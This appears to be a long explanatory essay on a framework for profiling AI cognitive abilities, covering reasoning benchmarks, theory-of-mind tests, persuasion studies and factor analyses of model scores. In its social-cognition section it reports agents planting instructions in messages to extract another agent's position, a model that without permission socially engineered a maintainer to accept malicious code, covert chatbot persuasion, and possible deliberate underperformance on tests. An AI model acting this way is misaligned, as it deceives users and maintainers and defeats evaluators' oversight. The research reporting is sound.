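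In one respect, the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people than the standard harness does, because the people in the study could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, though they had no scratch pad or code interpreter. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness too, and now reports both scores.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even when they succeeded.

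### When a new kind of puzzle becomes familiar

A test of fluid reasoning has to stay unfamiliar, which is difficult once developers know what kind of puzzle to expect. Even without access to the test's private games, they can train a model on many similar ones. The model may then solve the test games using learned knowledge, which Cattell called crystallised intelligence, instead of fluid reasoning.

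The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of this. Guanghan Ning tested models on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

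Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, although Witness can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations. A more convincing test would use many pairs of games. Both games in a pair would have the same number of rules and be similarly difficult for people, but only one would use common mechanics.

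When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

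### Proofs and experiments

AI systems have already helped to produce new mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part is ½. The positions of the other zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to a large number *x* is at most (√x × ln x) / (8π). When *x* is a trillion, that is about 1.1 million, compared with 37.6 billion primes.

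Google DeepMind announced another result in number theory on 2 December. According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, and a computer checked the main theorems. The conjecture is about factorisation in number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers. In the system of numbers *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. The class group measures this failure of unique factorisation. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted in the 1980s how often each kind of class group occurs.

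Both results required far more than applying a familiar technique. But people had already stated the conjectures, and the framework's definition of knowledge discovery also includes coming up with hypotheses and experiments. Mathematicians also worked with the AI systems, so the proofs don't show what the systems would have achieved alone.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the choice of experiments more directly. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments to separate the ability to choose them from the ability to program them. Opus used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts.

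That is a demanding comparison, since the best of several experts is well above the median adult. However, all eight tasks were in AI research, where an experiment can often run entirely on a computer. The result may not carry over to problems like choosing which drug to test in patients, which involve longer delays and risks that no simulation fully captures.

### Where the ball went

Tests of intuitive physics often cover things that a small child would notice. For example, someone who understands object permanence will find it odd if a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then lifts to reveal nothing. IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark by Florian Bordes and colleagues, uses computer-generated scenes of this kind to test the ability to tell possible events from impossible ones. People were nearly perfect, while most models did little better than guessing.

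Another 2025 benchmark, by Benno Krojer and colleagues, pairs almost identical videos that have the same question but opposite answers. This makes it harder to do well by using clues in the question. A system gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, so guessing between two answers succeeds 25% of the time. People scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%. Both sets of model scores are old, and current systems probably do better.

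In a newer result, GPT-6 Astra still fell about 40 percentage points short of people on Elorian's image test. On the question about a flag and the wind, however, a system may misjudge the flag's position even if it can correctly predict how wind affects flags. Testers could check this by giving it a written description of the flag and the viewpoint. If it then answered correctly, its problem was perception.

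Models do much better on written questions about everyday situations. In HellaSwag, a 2019 test by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, the test-taker picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short description. People scored about 95.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023. The questions were public, which may have raised GPT-4's score. Still, the gap between this result and those of the video tests suggests that a question's form can affect performance as much as the common sense it requires.

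### What one score would leave out

GPT-6 Astra did far better than most adults could on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it would rank near the bottom on Elorian's image test. The framework gives a system one score for problem solving. When results are this uneven, that score depends heavily on how testers combine them.

Suppose people average 5% on a very hard mathematics test and 93% on a test of everyday problems, while a system scores 98% on the first and 54% on the second. If testers averaged the two scores, people would get 49% and the system 76%, so the system would outperform almost everyone at "problem solving" despite failing nearly half the everyday questions. If testers instead converted each score to a percentile and averaged the percentiles, the system would land near the 50th percentile. If they took the lower percentile, it would land near zero.

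The choice matters less for people, because those who are good at one kind of problem tend to be good at others. There is less reason to expect this of AI systems. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in the mathematics of networks, but it scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI was puzzled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of the problem to the harness, but the model's success in mathematics would still have been a poor basis for predicting its performance on the games.

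Separate scores for the five types would be more useful than a single score. A removals company that wanted a system to plan how to load its vans could then check the system's common sense, which is hard to judge from a score in research mathematics.

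## Social cognition

The second composite ability, social cognition, covers dealing with people and other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues divide it into three parts. Social perception is interpreting cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. Theory of mind is reasoning about what others believe, want, feel or intend. Social skills involve understanding and following social norms. The appendix lists cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion as four such skills, and notes that deception and persuasion could count as harmful, depending on the context.

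Someone buying a used car might need all three parts. She hears the seller hesitate when she asks about the brakes (social perception), suspects he knows about a fault (theory of mind) and asks for a lower price (negotiation).

### Where Sally will look

The classic test of theory of mind checks whether a child understands that someone else can believe something false. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith acted out a story for children with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. The children were then asked where Sally would look for the marble when she came back.

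| Group | Children | Average verbal level | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 20 | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Children with Down's syndrome | 14 | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Other young children | 27 | Not tested (average age 4 years 5 months) | 23 (85%) |

All the children knew where the marble really was and where Sally had left it, so the autistic children hadn't lost track of the story. A general delay doesn't explain the result either, because the children with Down's syndrome had a lower verbal level and did much better. But the groups were small, and four of the autistic children passed.

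A photograph can be out of date in the same way as Sally's belief. In 1992 Leslie and Laila Thaiss reported that autistic children who failed questions about false beliefs could usually say what a photograph would show after someone had moved the object pictured in it. The children's difficulty therefore seems to have been with beliefs in particular.

Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher made a similar comparison in 2003 by scanning adults' brains while they read short stories. An area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. It responded little to descriptions of what people looked like, so mentioning a person wasn't enough to activate it. But in 2008 Jason Mitchell found that the area on the right side of the brain also responds when people redirect their attention. A group that included Saxe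 replied that the two responses come from neighbouring areas.

### Whether language explains it

The main objection to false-belief tests is that children need more than theory of mind to pass them. They also have to follow a story, understand a question about it and resist pointing to where a hidden object really is. In 2007 Karen Milligan and colleagues combined 104 studies of nearly 9,000 children under seven, and found that those with better language skills did better on false-belief tests, even after accounting for age. Deaf children whose parents don't sign also tend to pass later than deaf children who grow up with sign language.

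Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that a man with almost no grammar left could still pass tests of theory of mind. He is only one patient, but his case suggests that language helps children learn about beliefs more than it helps adults reason about them.

The objection is harder to dismiss for a language model, which might answer a question about Sally with the same general skill it uses for any other text. Testers could give it matched questions about photographs, and equal scores on the two sets would provide no evidence of a special ability to reason about beliefs. Whether the ability is special hardly matters for the framework, which is based on what a system does and in which a composite ability is expected to draw on others.

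### The cake in the cupboard

A correct answer to the Sally story is weak evidence of social cognition in a model that has been trained on hundreds of descriptions of it. Testers therefore write new stories and change small details to reverse the correct answer. For example, Marta might leave a cake in the fridge and go out, and Ben might then move it to the cupboard. The model has to predict where Marta will look first.

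| Added detail | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | Fridge |
| Marta watches Ben through the window | Cupboard |
| Ben texts Marta about it, but she has left her phone at home | Fridge |
| Ben texts Marta about it, and she replies "Thanks" | Cupboard |

A system that has only learned to name the first hiding place gets two of the four right. If credit requires answering all four correctly, that system scores zero, and one that guesses between the two places succeeds on average once in 16 attempts.

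In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that changes such as making a container transparent could make GPT-3.5 fail on stories it had seemed to understand. In a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski gave models credit for a story only if they handled all eight versions of it. GPT-4 solved 75% of the stories, about as many as six-year-olds do.

James Strachan and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2024, using data from 1,907 people. Their tests covered false beliefs, hints, irony and faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of them but did badly on faux pas. In a typical story, a visitor calls some curtains horrible, unaware that her friend has just bought them. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't include this information. It did very well when the researchers asked instead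 whether she more likely knew or didn't know. So GPT-4 could make the inference but tended not to commit to an answer. Llama 2, a weaker model, had seemed to beat people on this test, but follow-up questions suggested that it was simply inclined to answer that the speaker didn't know.

Later tests used harder stories. In work presented in 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for stories that models would get wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on some sets. Because the stories were selected to make models fail, this figure doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on ordinary stories. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

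### Knowing what someone thinks and acting on it

A system can correctly answer questions about what a person knows and still fail to use those answers to predict what the person will do. Yuling Gu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the shopper couldn't know about the mould, but it did only about as well as guessing when asked what the shopper would do next, which was to pay for the crisps.

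Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in a game of cooperation. Two players each choose one of two options and earn points only if they choose the same one, but each player prefers a different option. The fair solution is to alternate between the two options. When GPT-4 played with a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its own preferred option. It could predict the partner's next move when asked, and it began to alternate once the researchers had it make that prediction before every choice. People who played with this version coordinated more successfully.

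These results support testing theory of mind and social skills separately, at least in models of that period. They also mean that testers who use only written questions may overestimate how well a system would work with a colleague.

### Faces, voices and timing

Written tests leave out most of social perception. A listener can usually tell from the tone whether "Lovely, another meeting" is sincere or sarcastic. A written test has to put that clue into words, for instance by mentioning that the speaker sighed, so the system does not have to detect the sigh.

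In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test that Baron-Cohen's group revised in 2001, test-takers see photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Strachan's group found that GPT-4o did better than people on upright photographs but worse on upside-down ones. The test had been public for over two decades, so its items may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

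Single photographs also hide one way social perception can fail. A woman known as SM, who has damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, was very poor at recognising fear in faces. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she rarely looked at people's eyes. When they told her to look there, she recognised fear normally, but only as long as they kept reminding her. Her difficulty was partly one of attention, which a test that shows only the eyes would have missed because it leaves nothing else to look at.

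MuMA-ToM, a benchmark presented in 2025 by Haojun Shi and colleagues, uses video to test what viewers can infer from others' actions. Simulated characters move around a home, and the viewer has to judge, for example, whether one is trying to help or hinder another. People answered about 94% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 56%. Newer models may have closed much of that gap.

Conversation also requires timing. In a 2009 study of ten languages, Tanya Stivers and colleagues found that people answered yes-or-no questions after about a fifth of a second on average, so they must often plan a reply before the question ends. A long pause before "yes" can mean that the person's real answer is "no". Tests made of written stories cannot show whether a system would notice such a pause or avoid creating one by accident.

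### Bargaining and bluffing

A negotiation test that scores only the price would reward hard bargaining and miss the skill of finding a better deal. Suppose a seller will accept £600 or more for a piano, and a buyer will pay up to £800. A buyer who gets it for £650 captures £150 of the £200 at stake. If delivery would cost the seller £20 and is worth £100 to the buyer, including it adds £80 for the two of them to share.

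Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) studied a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Dominant agents were good at claiming value for themselves, but warm ones did better overall, partly because they reached more agreements. Some agents used tricks specific to AI, such as planting instructions in a message to make the other agent reveal its position. An agent can win a negotiation this way without showing any skill that would work on a person.

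Burnell and Kelly made social cognition one of the five tracks in the Kaggle competition, and Google is also testing it through games. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kaggle's platform for matches between models now includes a social deduction game. In such games, Werewolf for example, a few players have secret roles and must mislead the rest, who try to identify them. A match therefore tests both how well models deceive and how well they detect deception. However, a model may win because its opponents are easy to deceive, and matches between models can't show where any of them would rank among people.

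### Out-talking the debating champions

There is a much better human comparison for persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people and AI models try to change strangers' views on ten British policy questions in typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The strangers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the change in their ratings compared with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

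| Persuader | Number of people | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | About 14 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them studied the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

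The 132 members of the public were a representative British sample, which is close to the sample specified in the framework. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new person from that group would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more persuasive than the AI, which puts the AI above the 99.9th percentile for this kind of persuasion.

Speed accounts for much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Burnell and colleagues want to measure speed separately from the ten abilities, so the slowed-down score is arguably the right one for a cognitive profile. By that measure, the AI's effect would still be about twice that of ordinary people.

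The AI also seems to have won by supplying more information, so its win is only weak evidence that it understood its partners better. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Each group's persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of claims it made, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. The people being persuaded could hardly tell when a claim was false.

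In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, though, so they couldn't use their voices or faces.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, nor could they detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

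People in these experiments had also agreed to a conversation in which someone argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The secret arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

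The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, so it may have had few chances. Covert arguments might still be persuasive when people encounter them, but the small effect shows that a very high score in a persuasion test can translate into little influence in everyday use. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world. However, successful covert influence would be hard to spot, so a lack of known cases is only modest evidence that it is rare.

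### When a higher score is worse

Under the framework, a system that couldn't deceive anyone would not match the full range of human abilities, so a company that wanted a better profile would have a reason to train its system to lie more convincingly. Few customers would want an assistant that is better at deceiving them, although for most of the ten abilities they would want the system with the higher score.

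The ability to deceive has legitimate uses. A system needs some of it to write a detective story, play poker or help plan a surprise party, and understanding how people deceive helps in recognising fraud. Persuasion is even less clearly harmful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The framework defines persuasion as influencing people's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, which covers both. Testers could separate the two by checking a system's claims and reporting how persuasive it is when those claims are accurate.

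Burnell and colleagues address part of the problem by scoring only what a system can do. They leave what it tends to do, including how well it is aligned with human values, to other tests. A system could therefore score highly on the ability to deceive and still be honest in practice.

Tests of a model's ability to persuade often also measure its willingness to do so. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about them. Several models could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote one. If testers counted each refusal as a failed attempt, GPT-5.2 would look like a poor persuader.

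Refusals could greatly lower a system's social cognition score. Suppose testers average six equally weighted scores, for social perception, theory of mind and the four social skills, and a system is at the 80th percentile on each. If it then refuses every task involving deception or persuasion and gets zero for both, its average falls to 53. It would look barely better than the median person because of a policy that many people would welcome. Testers could avoid this by reporting refusals separately, or by leaving the two skills out of the average and publishing their scores separately as a warning.

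A low score can also be misleading. zxsimon, the competition winner, wondered whether models might deliberately play badly in a test. A system that is good at deception could hide that skill, so a low score on deception is weaker evidence of inability than a low score on arithmetic.

The definition of social skills blurs the distinction further, because it requires a system to follow social norms as well as understand them. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Without permission, the model used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This attempt might score well on a test of persuasion but should score poorly on a test of social norms, even though the model may have known that people disapprove of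 such behavior.

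## How separate the ten abilities are, and how the list compares with others

Psychologists have better evidence for separating some of the ten abilities than others. The table rates each one on that evidence, on how easily a test can isolate it, and on how well the human idea of it fits an AI system. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Ability | Evidence from people | Isolating it in a test | Fit with AI systems |
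|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Strong: people with agnosia keep their language and general ability | Fairly easy | Good, though people have no direct sense for text |
| Generation | Strong for speech and movement | Hard: most tasks also need planning | Partial: naming a screen position isn't like moving a hand |
| Attention | Strong for attention to places, weaker for the rest | Fairly easy: add distractors and compare | Uncertain: similar errors may have different causes |
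| Learning | Strong for skills, weak for a general split from memory | Moderate: needs material the system can't already know | Partial: training, context and notes all work differently |
| Memory | Strong, but mostly for divisions within memory | Easy for facts, harder for events | Partial: a context holds text word for word |
| Reasoning | Mixed: it may be several abilities | Easy to score, hard to rule out stored answers | Uncertain |
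| Metacognition | Moderate: few patients | Fairly easy for confidence, hard for the rest | Good for confidence, disputed for introspection |
| Executive functions | Moderate: related but distinct skills | Hard: every task needs something else too | Uncertain, especially for working memory |
| Problem solving | Good for fluid reasoning, weak for the whole | Not meant to be isolated | Good: a solution works whoever finds it |
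| Social cognition | Moderate: reasoning about beliefs seems distinct | Hard: language skill explains a lot | Partial: text leaves out faces and timing |

Much of the strongest evidence is for divisions within a single ability rather than between one ability and the other nine. Semantic dementia and developmental amnesia, for example, separate memory for facts from memory for events, but the framework gives memory a single score. The same research could therefore support a list of fifteen or twenty abilities. Burnell and colleagues wanted a practical list that covers the breadth of human intelligence, not a definitive account of cognition.

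### Skills that belong in two places

Burnell and colleagues accept that attentional and metacognitive control could count as executive functions, and that self-knowledge could count as knowledge about the world, which the framework places under memory. With all of these changes, metacognition would keep only one of its three parts, monitoring.

Other overlaps come from the way the list is arranged. Mathematics is split between reasoning and problem solving, and a word problem about two trains could go in either. Intuitive physics, time, space and causes are each split between memory and problem solving. Shifting attention between pieces of information, which is part of attention, is close to switching between tasks or ideas, which is part of executive functions.

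These double entries can make one weakness look like two. A system that doesn't know that water runs out of a tilted glass will lose marks for memory, and again for problem solving when it has to plan how to carry the glass. Testers could avoid this by first asking what happens to the water, then setting a task that depends on the answer. A system that gets only the first part right has the knowledge but can't apply it.

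### Why people's scores rise together

The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and researchers have since found it in many populations. To measure its strength, they often calculate the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it typically captures 40% to 60% of that variation.

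That range gives a rough idea of how strongly the ten abilities might correlate in people. If every pair of ten scores correlates at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + 9*r*) / 10.

A share of 40% implies a correlation of 0.33, and a share of 60% implies 0.56. If the ten abilities are as strongly correlated as the tests in those studies, about 4% to 11% of people would be above the median on all ten.

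Spearman thought the scores rise together because they all depend on the general factor, g, which he compared to mental energy. Estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, which supports the idea of g but doesn't prove that it is a single thing in the mind.

Suppose there are three unrelated mental processes, A, B and C. One test draws equally on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on C and A. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so their scores correlate at 0.5. A single general factor would fit these scores perfectly, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

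Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a similar explanation of g in 2016, called process overlap theory. They propose that any mental test draws on several processes. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others, mostly executive processes such as keeping a goal in mind, are used in many kinds of test. In this theory, scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same executive processes, and g summarises those correlations but doesn't cause them.

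Kovacs and Conway also think executive processes act as a bottleneck. Someone with an excellent vocabulary can still fail a difficult verbal puzzle by losing track of the question, and knowing more words won't help. If Kovacs and Conway are right, a person's executive functions should affect their scores for most of the other nine abilities. Burnell and colleagues cite the theory to support their point that the basic abilities overlap.

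The theory gives little reason to expect the same correlations in machines. The correlations would depend on which processes an AI system uses for each test, and those may differ from the ones people use.

### How many dimensions explain AI scores

Many leaderboards treat their benchmarks as measures of unrelated abilities, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls a naive assumption. Researchers can test this assumption by treating AI models like people taking a set of mental tests.

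In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ryan Burnell, Hao, Conway and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that explained 82% of the variation, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so improving one ability might harm another. But the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and 29 models is a small sample.

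Later analyses have mostly found one dominant factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a general factor in 2024. Their analysis also included a second factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found a single factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found the same with recent leading models.

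| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Recent leading models | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are higher than the 40% to 60% found in people, partly because the researchers compared older models with newer ones, which are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 3 to 16 because both increase with age. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adjusted for release date, the share fell from 90% to 77%.

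Krakauer also found signs that the dimension is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But these figures come from only eight and four models, too few to establish a trend.

Other analyses have found more than one dimension. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number predicts a model's scores well, but cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second dimension, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors, including social and ethical judgement. Its method keeps the factors uncorrelated, which tends to spread any general factor across all eight.

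If one dimension explained most of the variation, ten scores would add little to a ranking of models, because the best model on one ability would usually be the best on the rest. Three factors like those from 2023 would justify about three scores, not ten. Eight factors would better support a long list, though not necessarily this one.

However, none of these results shows that the ten abilities are inseparable in machines. The most common benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and few measure attention or metacognition. A factor analysis can't find an ability that none of its tests measure. To settle the question, researchers would need at least two or three tests of each ability and scores from many models. They could then check whether two attention tests correlate more strongly with each other than with a memory test.

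### Jagged profiles

Models can also have very uneven profiles even if a single dimension explains all the differences between their scores. Suppose three models are at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of people in mathematics, and at the 5th, 10th and 14th in vision. Their scores on the two abilities correlate perfectly, so a single number is enough to rank them. Yet all three are far better than most people at mathematics and far worse at vision. Factor analysis of models doesn't show this unevenness because it compares them only with one another, while the framework's profiles compare them with people.

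Researchers call such unevenness "jaggedness". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, and limit the result to between −3 and 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that performs equally well on every task, relative to people, scores zero.

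Their example has two tasks, the mathematics competition AIME and the puzzles of the first ARC-AGI test.

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more on the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak.

People are uneven too. If their scores on two tasks correlated at 0.5, the average person would have an index of about 0.4, so even Gemini 3 Pro was about twice as jagged. The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The human mathematics scores come from strong school mathematicians, and the puzzle scores from a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3. Morris and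 colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to gaps in training data. Models learn mostly from what people write and do, which reveals little about some of the brain functions involved. A chess record, for example, shows the moves but not what the player noticed and rejected. This could explain why models do better at tasks that people routinely write about, but not why one model is more jagged than another trained on similar data. Morris and colleagues also consider that jaggedness may be temporary, and that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to overcome any weakness.

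Burnell is also an author of the jaggedness paper, which raises two concerns about lists of cognitive abilities. Such lists may draw attention to human-like skills and away from skills that only machines have. And without evidence that scores on cognitive tests predict practical performance, users can't tell what a peak or dip in those scores means for them.

### Two other lists

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, lists ten components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has more than ten broad abilities. One version of the theory has 16, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which notes that Hendrycks and colleagues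 left out six physical or sensory ones.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, with nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is roughly equal to human ability. The OECD placed the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but those ratings are now well out of date for most of the scales.

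| Topic | Google DeepMind | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Separate ability | Part of reasoning and working memory | No scale of its own |
| Metacognition | Separate ability | No component of its own | Combined with critical thinking |
| Social skills | Separate ability | Spread over knowledge, vision and reasoning | Separate scale |
| Mathematics | Part of reasoning and problem solving | Separate component | No scale of its own |
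| Speed | Measured separately | Separate component | No scale of its own |
| Creativity | Covered indirectly | Partly covered by producing many ideas | Separate scale |
| Physical movement | Part of generation | Left out | Two scales |

Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on about a century of factor analysis, which is an advantage, but the factors this method finds depend on which tests psychologists chose to give people. Attention, metacognition and social cognition could be important for AI systems even if they rarely appear as separate factors in those tests. The OECD's scales are easier for a policymaker to read, but a five-level scale can't show small differences between systems.

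The lists also differ in how they score a system. Hendrycks and colleagues score each component out of 10 and add the scores, with a total of 100 meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because points for speed can offset a complete inability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with a total of 90 could still have no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the score for every component.

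GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe using a long context to make up for missing long-term memory as a "capability contortion", because it hides a weakness and won't work for tasks that last weeks. A test with a long enough delay would expose the same weakness under Google DeepMind's framework.

Aguilera Briones argues that such definitions measure different things. The 2023 DeepMind scale measures how well and how broadly a system performs, Hendrycks and colleagues' list measures its psychological profile, and Chollet's definition measures how efficiently it learns new skills.

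### Speed, creativity and real work

Keeping speed off the list seems right for a cognitive profile, because moving a model to faster chips can halve its response time without changing its answers. But speed matters a lot to users. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a bug in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

The case for leaving out creativity is weaker. Burnell and colleagues observe that people usually call an output creative if it is both new and good, and that judging quality is hardest when the output is very new. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for as many uses of a pencil as possible. Counting the answers is easy, but a model could list hundreds of dull ones. Human judges could rate the quality without knowing which answers came from people. Their ratings would be subjective, but so would many of the judgements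 testers have to make about tone of voice or negotiation.

A company might learn from a trial of actual work that an AI agent mishandles one invoice in ten. It couldn't have worked out that error rate from the agent's cognitive profile, though the profile might help explain whether the agent overlooks details or forgets instructions.

### Whether a human test works on a machine

A test can be valid for people and measure something else in a machine. For example, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of spatial working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already searched. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so remembering the moves caused much of their difficulty.

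The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. In one condition, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the boxes that contained no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have, whereas people struggle to remember it. But since the text almost removed the difficulty, GPT-5's main problem may have been reading the images, in which case a test designed for working memory measured perception instead.

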